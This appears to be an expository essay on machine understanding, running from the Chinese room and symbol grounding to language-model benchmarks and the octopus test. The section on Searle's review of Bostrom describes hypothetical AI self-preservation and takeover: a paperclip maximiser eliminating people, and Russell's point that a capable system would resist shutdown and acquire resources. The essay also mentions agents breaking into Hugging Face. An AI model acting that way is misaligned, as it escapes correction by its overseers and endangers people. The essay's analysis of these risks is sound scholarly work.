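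The last of the four is Turing's answer to Jefferson, that people judge by behaviour whether others understand and should judge computers the same way. Searle replied briefly that he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think that a robot had a mind if it behaved just like a person, until we learned that it was running a program. Like Jefferson, he never used behaviour as his criterion for understanding. But if two speakers behave alike in every situation and only one really understands, no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. The difference would not help anyone predict what a machine will do, though it would still matter to anyone who wants to know whether the machine can suffer.

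None of these disputes has ended. In *The Chinese Room Argument*, Damper found that AI researchers generally agreed that Searle was somehow wrong but still debated exactly why.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defended Searle against the systems reply, recast the Chinese room as a problem that engineers could work on. In a 1990 paper he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never reaches anything the symbols are about. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get a meaning that comes neither from other symbols nor from a person interpreting them.

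In Harnad's solution, a system first learns to sort what its sensors pick up, so that it can tell horses from other animals and striped things from plain ones, and it attaches the words "horse" and "stripes" to those abilities. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it meets. Harnad thought that this escaped Searle's answer to the robot reply, because a man can follow a computer's rules without understanding, but sensing is not symbol manipulation, and he would have to actually see to do that part of the system's work.

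Engineers can meet a demand for grounding in this sense. They can add a camera, train the system and check whether it picks out the zebra, so they could refute the claim that a system lacks grounding by building a better machine. (The octopus argument of 2020 is a related point about programs that learn only from text.) But Harnad argued in 2012 that even a robot whose symbols were grounded in the world would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding, and adding sensors does not settle whether a robot has feeling.

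### What the room can do

Searle's argument puts no limit on what a computer can do, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers were perfect. Suppose the people outside the room ask, in Chinese, how to get past the security of a particular bank. If the program is good enough to answer as an expert would, Searle hands out a plan that works without knowing that it concerns a bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it following his notebooks. The entry uses the case to argue that Searle is not the agent who did it, but the case also shows that the robot could do this damage even if nobody inside it understood Chinese.

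For decades this had little practical importance. In 2001, Damper thought a program able to pass Turing's test was so far off that it amounted to science fiction, and that philosophers could learn nothing from imagining one. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about restaurants, whereas language models now write many pages of text that their makers could not have predicted.

An early public test came in February 2011, when IBM's computer Watson competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Information Today's *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011) reports that Watson won the $1 million prize by beating Ken Jennings, who had the longest winning run in the show's history, and Brad Rutter, who had won the most money. Watson gathered thousands of candidate answers to each clue and estimated which was best. When it was confident, it could also press the buzzer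 within about ten milliseconds, an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

Searle commented on Watson's win in the *Wall Street Journal*, under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Warthen shared the piece in *Just FYI* for readers who felt humans were inadequate. In it, Searle retold the story of the Chinese room and applied it to Watson. His argument would have applied equally if Watson had lost or had answered every clue correctly, so the contest did not test his view.

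Other critics pointed to one of Watson's mistakes. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and its second largest for a battle. Jennings and Rutter wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. The New Atlantis (2011) explained that no words in the clue were strongly associated with Chicago, and that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports knows that Toronto is not in the United States. MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) quotes the MIT researcher Boris Katz, who thought such blunders showed that Watson was incapable of anything like human cognition. Katz's evidence is about Watson's performance, so it doesn't apply to a later system that gets such clues right.

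That kind of evidence also matters more for safety. The health insurer WellPoint chose Watson in September 2011 to help doctors make diagnoses and suggest treatments, as Discover reported. Patients have reason to care whether Watson will make a medical error like its Toronto mistake, but not whether it knows that it is practising medicine. Schank, whose programs had started the argument, eventually adopted a view close to Searle's. In 1978 he had said that one of his programs understood stories, meaning that it could link the events in them into a causal chain. By 2015 he was saying that no computer can understand what people tell it, and that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying". His standard for understanding had become stricter as the machines improved, even though this meant giving up a claim he had made for his own work.

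### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human abilities. He argued that such a machine could be disastrous without being cruel. In his best-known example, a machine's makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people will try to stop it from turning everything into paperclips, so it gets rid of the people first.

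Searle reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* that October, together with one by Luciano Floridi, another Oxford philosopher. The review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", argues explicitly from "no understanding" to "no danger". Searle began by distinguishing things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. He put machine computation in the second group. In a passage that appears in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he said that when he adds 2 and 2, the computation is real whether or not anybody is watching, but that a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes, which become a computation when a conscious being interprets them as one.

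Searle argued that Deep Blue had not literally beaten Kasparov at chess, since winning requires a player to know that he is playing. Superintelligent computers, he wrote, would likewise have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He said that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but that computers have no beliefs or desires that could lead them to set out to destroy humanity. He concluded that the prospect of their rising up and killing us by themselves "is not a real danger".

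Searle's argument in the review relies more on consciousness than his 1980 argument did, which was mainly about intentionality. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as a proof about consciousness as well, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this change. The change is not an example of the AI effect, because no machine had passed a test that would have forced him to make it. But it meant that readers of the review had to accept a link between motives and consciousness that the Chinese room had not established.

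The calculator argument would not make anyone safer even if it were sound. Searle himself says the electrical changes are real whatever anyone thinks of them. Those changes can move a robot's arm or transfer money out of an account. New Savanna objects that it hardly matters what people call the machine if it is now arguing the point with them.

### What Bostrom, Russell and others replied

Bostrom had answered Searle before the review appeared. His definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal" about consciousness. In a footnote he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, and added that "this seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle mentioned neither passage, according to *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control.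 Searle also wrote that Bostrom expected intelligent computers soon, but Bostrom had said that the experts in a 2013 survey, who gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, gave too little probability to later dates.

Four years earlier, Chalmers had dealt with all objections of this kind in a paper on the idea of an intelligence explosion. He disagreed with Searle about machine minds but set the disagreement aside by defining intelligence by behaviour alone. If systems produce apparently superintelligent outputs, he wrote, they will transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked an online forum whether Searle's review meant that people working on AI risk were wasting their time, and one commenter replied with this passage. The commenter also pointed out that Searle had argued from a comparison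 between human thought and a spell-checker, which tells us little about programs in general.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the danger more exactly in a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes. His main concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well an action serves the objective people gave the machine. That objective may not match what people value. If the objective depends on only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes.

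A small example shows why. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program has 10 hours of staff time to divide between treating patients (*t*) and cleaning the wards (*c*), and staff treat three patients an hour. Its designers tell it to treat as many patients as possible:

maximise 3*t*, where *t* + *c* = 10

The best score is 30, with *t* = 10 and *c* = 0. Nobody cleans the wards, because cleaning uses up time and earns no points. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would also tend to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. The problem is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, except that this system would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

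Searle had written that in building an artificial brain, the inner processes matter and the behaviour does not. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that the danger of AI is in its behaviour. He pointed out that Google was already working hard to make self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were malicious. He also expected people to be careless with superintelligent machines because they would be using the machines to compete with each other.

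MIRI borrowed Searle's own example, Deep Blue. A person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them, would care more about how good Deep Blue is at winning than about whether it really plays chess. MIRI also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost the company $440 million, though the algorithms had no malice.

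### Does malice have to be real?

Searle had anticipated part of this. He granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, since nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. But he wrote that if the worry is about "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness.

Searle's argument is a fair answer to people who are afraid that a machine will come to hate them. Hatred is partly a feeling, so if computers feel nothing, they don't hate anyone. But the argument doesn't answer Bostrom or Russell, whose arguments don't depend on machines hating anyone. To conclude that machines without real motives pose no real danger, Searle needed to show that they cannot make plans and remove obstacles as machines with real motives would. That was hard for him to show, because the Chinese room argument supposes that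 a system can behave just like someone who understands.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström pressed this point by accepting everything Searle said about consciousness. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he calls a computer's imitation of a desire a "z-desire", where the z stands for "zombie". A chess program that tunes itself by playing thousands of games may develop a strong tendency to put both rooks on a particular file, although no programmer told it to. On Searle's account the program has only a z-desire to move its rooks there, but it still moves them. A superintelligent machine with a z-desire to get rid of humanity would be no less dangerous than one with a real desire to do so.

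Searle could still be right about the danger if machines need something like human consciousness to plan, or to model other minds, as well as people do. MIRI concedes that they might. Unconscious machines would then be less capable and therefore less of a threat. But this is an empirical claim about what machines can do, and a capable unconscious machine would refute it. Searle's thought experiment gives no reason to believe it.

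Searle's view makes more sense as a claim about responsibility. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers endanger us only if people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. A machine with no will of its own can't be blamed for what it does, so people remain responsible. But Knight Capital was not misusing its software, and its programmers did not want what happened. Dividing the danger into misuse and malicious machines leaves out accidents, which are most of what Russell was worried about.

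Searle does not seem to have taken up these replies when he had the chance. The New York Review of Books later printed a letter from Floridi with a response from Searle, who discussed only Floridi's theory of information. In his letter, Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know anything, and called them no cleverer than a toaster. But he thought that they outperform people in more and more tasks, and that the pressing problem was what people's surroundings were gradually enabling these systems to do.

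Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar at the University of Illinois, also accepted that computers have no psychology without being reassured by it. Writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), he said that the greater danger was already here, because people often behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. This is Weizenbaum's worry about misplaced trust, which O'Gorman reached from the same premise Searle had used to reassure people.

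### Brooks: a tool, not a threat

A month after Searle's review, Rodney Brooks told people worried about malevolent AI to relax. His essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), is often paired with the review, but its argument was mostly about what machines could not yet do. His main example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company he had co-founded. When its sensors detect the sound of dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it doesn't know that people produce the dirt or that houses exist. Brooks said that nobody could simply connect Watson's knowledge to such a robot because of the symbol grounding problem, and that there had been little progress on that problem in decades.

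He thought that an AI would need both an intention and an understanding of human goals to be evil towards people. To succeed, it would also need hands or other tools better than ours, and a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them. He expected this to take centuries, and wrote that with spectacular luck AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. The technology site Motherboard told its readers that he made an excellent case.

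Brooks was talking about abilities, so events can prove him wrong, and on some points they have. He said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, does not help a machine explain how it knows something or work out what would follow if a fact were false. Language models, which are built with deep learning, now routinely do both. In a later video quoted by The Robot Report, he said that no AI system has "any intentionality" and that all of them are "very narrow tools". Only the second claim depends on what the systems can do, and it has held up poorly.

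His timetable was shaky even in 2014. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 past forecasts as evidence that nobody can predict human-level AI, and then forecast that it was centuries away. Sotala pointed out the inconsistency in a comment, saying that their results were a reason not to be confident in either direction. MIRI added that even with a long wait, people would want to start early if they could build a general AI in 200 years but needed 250 to build a safe one.

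Brooks also assumed, as Searle did, that a dangerous machine must be malevolent. His list of requirements is reasonable for a machine that sets out to defeat humanity, but a machine can do serious damage without meeting many of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need hands or malice to do it.

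## 2011 to 2026: tests of understanding that machines went on to pass

Watson's critics said it had won *Jeopardy!* in 2011 without understanding the clues, which made a quiz look like a poor test of understanding. That same year, the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test he thought was better. Other researchers later proposed their own, most with a human score to beat, and machines have since passed the best known of them.

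### Pronouns and common sense

Levesque called his test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in a 1972 thesis by Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, such as:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" must be the trophy if "it" is too large, and the suitcase if "it" is too small. The grammar is the same either way, so readers can't use it to tell which is meant. Levesque thought they relied on common sense, in this case the knowledge that an object has to be smaller than whatever it goes into.

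He also tried to block shortcuts. He ruled out, for example, a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Each machine would get one sentence from a pair, picked at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" would work only half the time. People get about 95 per cent right.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the only contest took place in 2016. True schemas are hard to write, so the organisers began with 60 pronoun problems from books and other published texts. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58 per cent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the standard collection of schemas to 2018, at 57.1 per cent. Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent with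 a language model in May 2019, and Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent that November.

Sakaguchi's group had built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid internet workers, because they thought the original test had become too easy to game. They filtered out problems that a model could solve from superficial cues. But WinoGrande was also useful for training, and the model that scored 90.1 per cent on the original test had been trained on it.

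In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had already been wrong about chess, wrote to Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who wrote most of the schemas. He predicted that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques without solving the problem of understanding. Davis and his co-authors now say he was right. They think the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but was never an adequate test of common sense. They say they wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do the same.

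There is evidence that models used shortcuts, but shortcuts explain only part of the score. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in one version of the collection. For example, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, which people say of roofs far more often than of trees. A machine that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score 155 out of 273 on average, or 57 per cent, well short of 90. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that changing the training and marking more strictly lowered scores considerably. But the models they studied had been trained on this kind of task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the finding does not cover models without such training.

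They also had a practical reason for caution. A self-driving car has to get things right nearly all the time, and a good score on pronouns is no evidence that it will. They suggested replacing the schemas with harder tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. They set no pass mark for these tasks, and language models now do both every day.

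### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018, Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combined nine language tasks into one score. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. People averaged about 87 out of 100, and models exceeded that score in mid-2019. By then Wang and colleagues had released SuperGLUE, with harder tasks, on which people averaged 89.8. A system that used Google's language model BERT scored about 71 at the start, and Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 in January 2021.

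The human scores came from internet workers with only brief training in the tasks, so a careful person could probably do better. Microsoft's own researchers said that DeBERTa was nowhere near human-level understanding, because people are much better at using what they learn from one task to do another. Wang and colleagues had offered the benchmarks as a way to measure progress and had not claimed that beating the human average would amount to understanding language as people do, so Microsoft's researchers were not changing the standard.

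### The word that gave the answer away

In 2019 BERT also came within three points of people on a test of reasoning about arguments, and the score turned out to mean very little. Each item has a claim and a reason for it, and the machine has to choose the statement that connects them. One item, in paraphrase, runs:

- Claim: Google's hold on web search is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: anyone is free to search with something else.
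- Option A: rival search engines don't send their users to Google.
- Option B: every rival search engine sends its users to Google.

Option A is correct because people would not really have a choice if every other search engine led back to Google. BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, while people with no training in the task averaged 80.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT knew enough about monopolies and search engines to do this. They found that some words appeared more often in correct options than in wrong ones. The strongest cue was "not". When only one of the two options contained it, that option was correct 61 per cent of the time across the whole collection. They then trained BERT on the options without the claim or the reason, so that it had no argument to follow. Its best run still scored 71 per cent.

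To remove the cues, they added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. In the copy that claims Google *is* a harmful monopoly, option B becomes the correct answer. Any word that was a cue for the right option in the original is therefore a cue for the wrong one in the copy. On the new test, BERT's best score was 53 per cent and its average was 50, the same as guessing.

It was fair to make this test harder, because anyone who can follow the original arguments can also follow them with the claim reversed. Niven and Kao had also found the shortcut directly, rather than inferring one from a machine's high score. BERT scored above chance when they trained it on altered items too, but they attributed this to other cues that the training and test items shared. Their result applies to BERT on this task, and later models need to be tested separately.

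### Questions that any adult could answer

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred to write his own questions and publish the machines' mistakes. In January 2020 he tried some on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. One question described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Another was about where to find clothes that somebody had dropped off at the dry cleaner's, and GPT-2's answer was "my mom's house".

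That August, Marcus and Davis tested its successor, GPT-3. In one story they gave it to continue, a thirsty person absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. It got about half of their questions right, and they concluded that it was not a reliable interpreter of the world. They were looking for weaknesses, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use.

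The blogger Scott Alexander reran many of the questions in 2022 and found that each new model answered more of them correctly. Marcus replied that companies might have trained their models on his published examples, and that fixing particular errors did not give a model a reliable picture of the world. His worry about training was reasonable, because the questions were public. But he and Davis had never said how many correct answers would change their minds, and without such a threshold a critic can keep citing new mistakes for as long as a model makes any.

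In May 2022, shortly before Alexander's test, Marcus published a list of five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including watching a film and explaining what is going on, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI can prove him wrong by doing these things, whereas answering the earlier questions correctly could not have proved him wrong.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

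François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at any particular task. With enough training data, he argued, a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system that is poor at coping with anything new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His formula is long, but for a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, its core is roughly

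difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. The difficulty is greater the more a task differs from what the system has practised. If one player masters a new game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, the quick learner is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The test-taker works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill green outlines with yellow, but only if they are fully closed. The puzzles call for no language or factual knowledge, and each has its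 own rule, so memorising answers to old ones shouldn't help.

At first machines did badly. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* puts the average person's score on some of the easier puzzles at about 85 per cent.

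In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising advance and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison 2024). But in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the contests, he wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He predicted that o3 might score below 30 per cent on a new version of the test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

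ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with half a minute for the originals. Chollet's prediction held at first. IntuitionLabs reports that no system scored above 5 per cent early that year, but by December the best had reached 54 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup on the third version, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

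| Version | Released | Scores around release | Best scores by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5% at most | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 100% with the developer's own memory system, 81.2% with the standard setup |

The foundation made a third version partly to test whether an AI could explore and set its own goals, which static puzzles cannot show. It also made the new version because it suspected that models had been trained on huge numbers of computer-generated puzzles resembling the hidden test puzzles. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 3 received a grid as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta.

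This shows that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because so much of it is public. It doesn't show that the model was trained on puzzles close to the hidden ones. But Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by experience, so heavy practice would lower a system's credit even if nobody cheated. He had said so in 2019, before any model did well. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about high scores on the original puzzles by asking whether a model that finds a rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

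### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, turn-based video games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions they take, so pressing buttons at random lowers it, but thinking between moves does not. The foundation decided in advance that an AI would beat the test if it needed no more actions than people do, on average, in games it had never seen.

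In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for those two leading models. In one common failure, a model correctly saw what a single move did but misunderstood how the game worked. The missing understanding here was a world model, and the error was visible in the models' own reasoning.

In July OpenAI partly blamed the test for its models' low scores. The Decoder explained that the official setup, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and summarise what had happened earlier. ARC Prize defended its setup as the fair way to compare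 companies' models. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but not for comparing them with people, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's reasoning. With OpenAI's system and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The median counts only people who finished the level, so weaker players did not lower the human standard. The organisers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, and they admitted they had been wrong.

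Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It used a shorthand that it made up for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted, which way the player faced and which moves had to come next. This is a world model, whether or not Astra is conscious. The games are simpler than life, because the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Still, in less than six months the March scores were no longer evidence that AI could not find its way around an unfamiliar environment.

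ARC Prize said that Astra had passed the test but was not AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI. Its report calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". The tests have therefore changed, while the definition of intelligence behind them has stayed the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that such benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The move from grids to games only partly answers this objection.

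A fourth version, due in early 2027, will be harder to reconcile with what Chollet said in 2024. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so a model's failure might not show that AI still can't do something ordinary people find easy. The organisers already accept that AI can work through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. It would help if they said, before the first scores come in, whether a proof like that counts as a new idea.

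### Which definitions moved

The verdicts below ask whether critics stated the criterion beforehand, whether a machine met it, and whether anyone found independent evidence of a shortcut.

| Test | Stated criterion | Date passed | What people said afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Accuracy close to that of people, about 95% | Nearly, in November 2019 (90.1%) | Kocijan and colleagues: never an adequate test of common sense | Moved, with partial justification: known shortcuts explain some of the score |
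| GLUE and SuperGLUE | Average human score | Mid-2019 and January 2021 | DeBERTa's makers: still far from human understanding | Did not move: nobody had equated the score with understanding |
| Argument test | Human score of 80% | BERT came close in 2019 (77%) | Niven and Kao: BERT had learned nothing about arguments | Fair correction: they found the shortcut and removed it |
| Marcus and Davis's questions | None | No pass mark, though later models fixed most of the errors | Marcus: models may have trained on the answers and still lack a dependable picture of the world | No clear verdict, for want of a criterion |
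| ARC-AGI-1 | 85% for the main prize | December 2024, above the cost limit | Chollet: a major advance, but not AGI | Definition stayed fixed; evidence of heavy practice is suggestive |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85% for the main prize | By June 2026 | ARC Prize: models had probably practised on similar puzzles | Definition stayed fixed; same doubt about practice |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No more actions than people need | September 2026, with OpenAI's memory system | ARC Prize: bar cleared, but not AGI | Did not move: the organisers had said this at launch |

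## 2020 to 2022: the octopus test and the stochastic parrot

Niven and Kao had shown that one model, BERT, could score well on one test without following the arguments in it. Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University in Germany, took this as a sign of a more general problem. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they argued that no system can learn what language means from text alone, however much text it gets. The next year, in a paper about the harm such systems could do, Bender and three co-authors called them "stochastic parrots".

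### What the octopus lacks

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything in language that an observer can record, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning, in their account, connects form to something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across or get done. Meaning is then a relation

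M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that speakers can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

Suppose a dinner guest says "It's cold in here" because she wants the host to shut the window. Another guest could use the same words to compliment the air conditioning, so M pairs the sentence with at least two intents, and the host has to work out which one applies. Bender and Koller use a further relation, C ⊆ E × S, to pair expressions with their standing meanings. A sentence's standing meaning s stays the same whoever is speaking (here, that the temperature is low). They think that listeners start from s and use what they know about the speaker and the situation to work out the intent i.

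This is understanding in the sense of grounding. It doesn't require the listener to be conscious or to have intents of its own.

To show what goes wrong without grounding, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

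As long as A only wants company, O does well, because a reply to small talk only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how to improve it. O has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to praise messages of that kind, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the Turing test at this point if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed.

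The octopus resembles the man in the Chinese room, but Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect. Bender and Koller denied that a system trained only on form could perform that well. They predicted that it would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep finding new things to say about a changing world and no stock of old replies could cover them.

Bender and Koller make the same point with two shorter thought experiments. In one, a model reads all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, never sees a program run, and then has to work out what a program will output. In the other, a model reads English and separately looks at photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair because the data leave out what the model would need, and say that this is their point. They also cite evidence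 that babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after playing with a Mandarin speaker, but not after watching Mandarin television.

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text. They accepted that a system could learn part of the meaning from data that carries some information beyond form, such as captioned photographs or exercises with marked answers. Java code on GitHub also includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should output, and they granted that a learner equipped to recognise such checks would have partial grounding.

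One weakness of the story is that O only overhears two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides, engineering manuals and thousands of accounts of bears. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of form is irrelevant. That seems right for picking a coconut out of a pile of objects but wrong for improving a catapult, because people have written down which designs break and why, and a reader can pass that on without having seen rope.

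### Bears and sums

Bender and Koller also tested the bear scenario on a real system, GPT-2. They prompted it to continue a story in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only sticks, asks a survivalist what to do. They printed the first five completions. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head. A third contained only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

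They then gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a conversation. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

That last claim, that a pure language model could not add three and five, was false by the time Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. At the end of May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was a pure language model in their sense. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's test and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. Memory can't explain the three-digit score, because OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 was much worse at longer sums, with about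 25 per cent right at four digits and 9 per cent at five, so it had not learned addition the way a schoolchild does.

Today's chatbots do the sum easily and give sensible advice about the bear. They are weaker evidence against the 2020 argument than GPT-3 was, because their makers also train them on human ratings, worked problems and usually images, which Bender and Koller had exempted from their argument. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay, separates the different claims people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". A commenter on it gives "any pure LM" as a favourite example of a claim that critics have quietly dropped.

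### A paper about danger

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took the argument about form as settled and asked what would follow if companies kept building larger language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had together led Google's AI ethics team. The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random in a way that follows probabilities. Stuart Russell's phrase "randomized parrots" partly inspired the name, though his own warnings are about badly chosen objectives and have nothing to do with whether machines understand.

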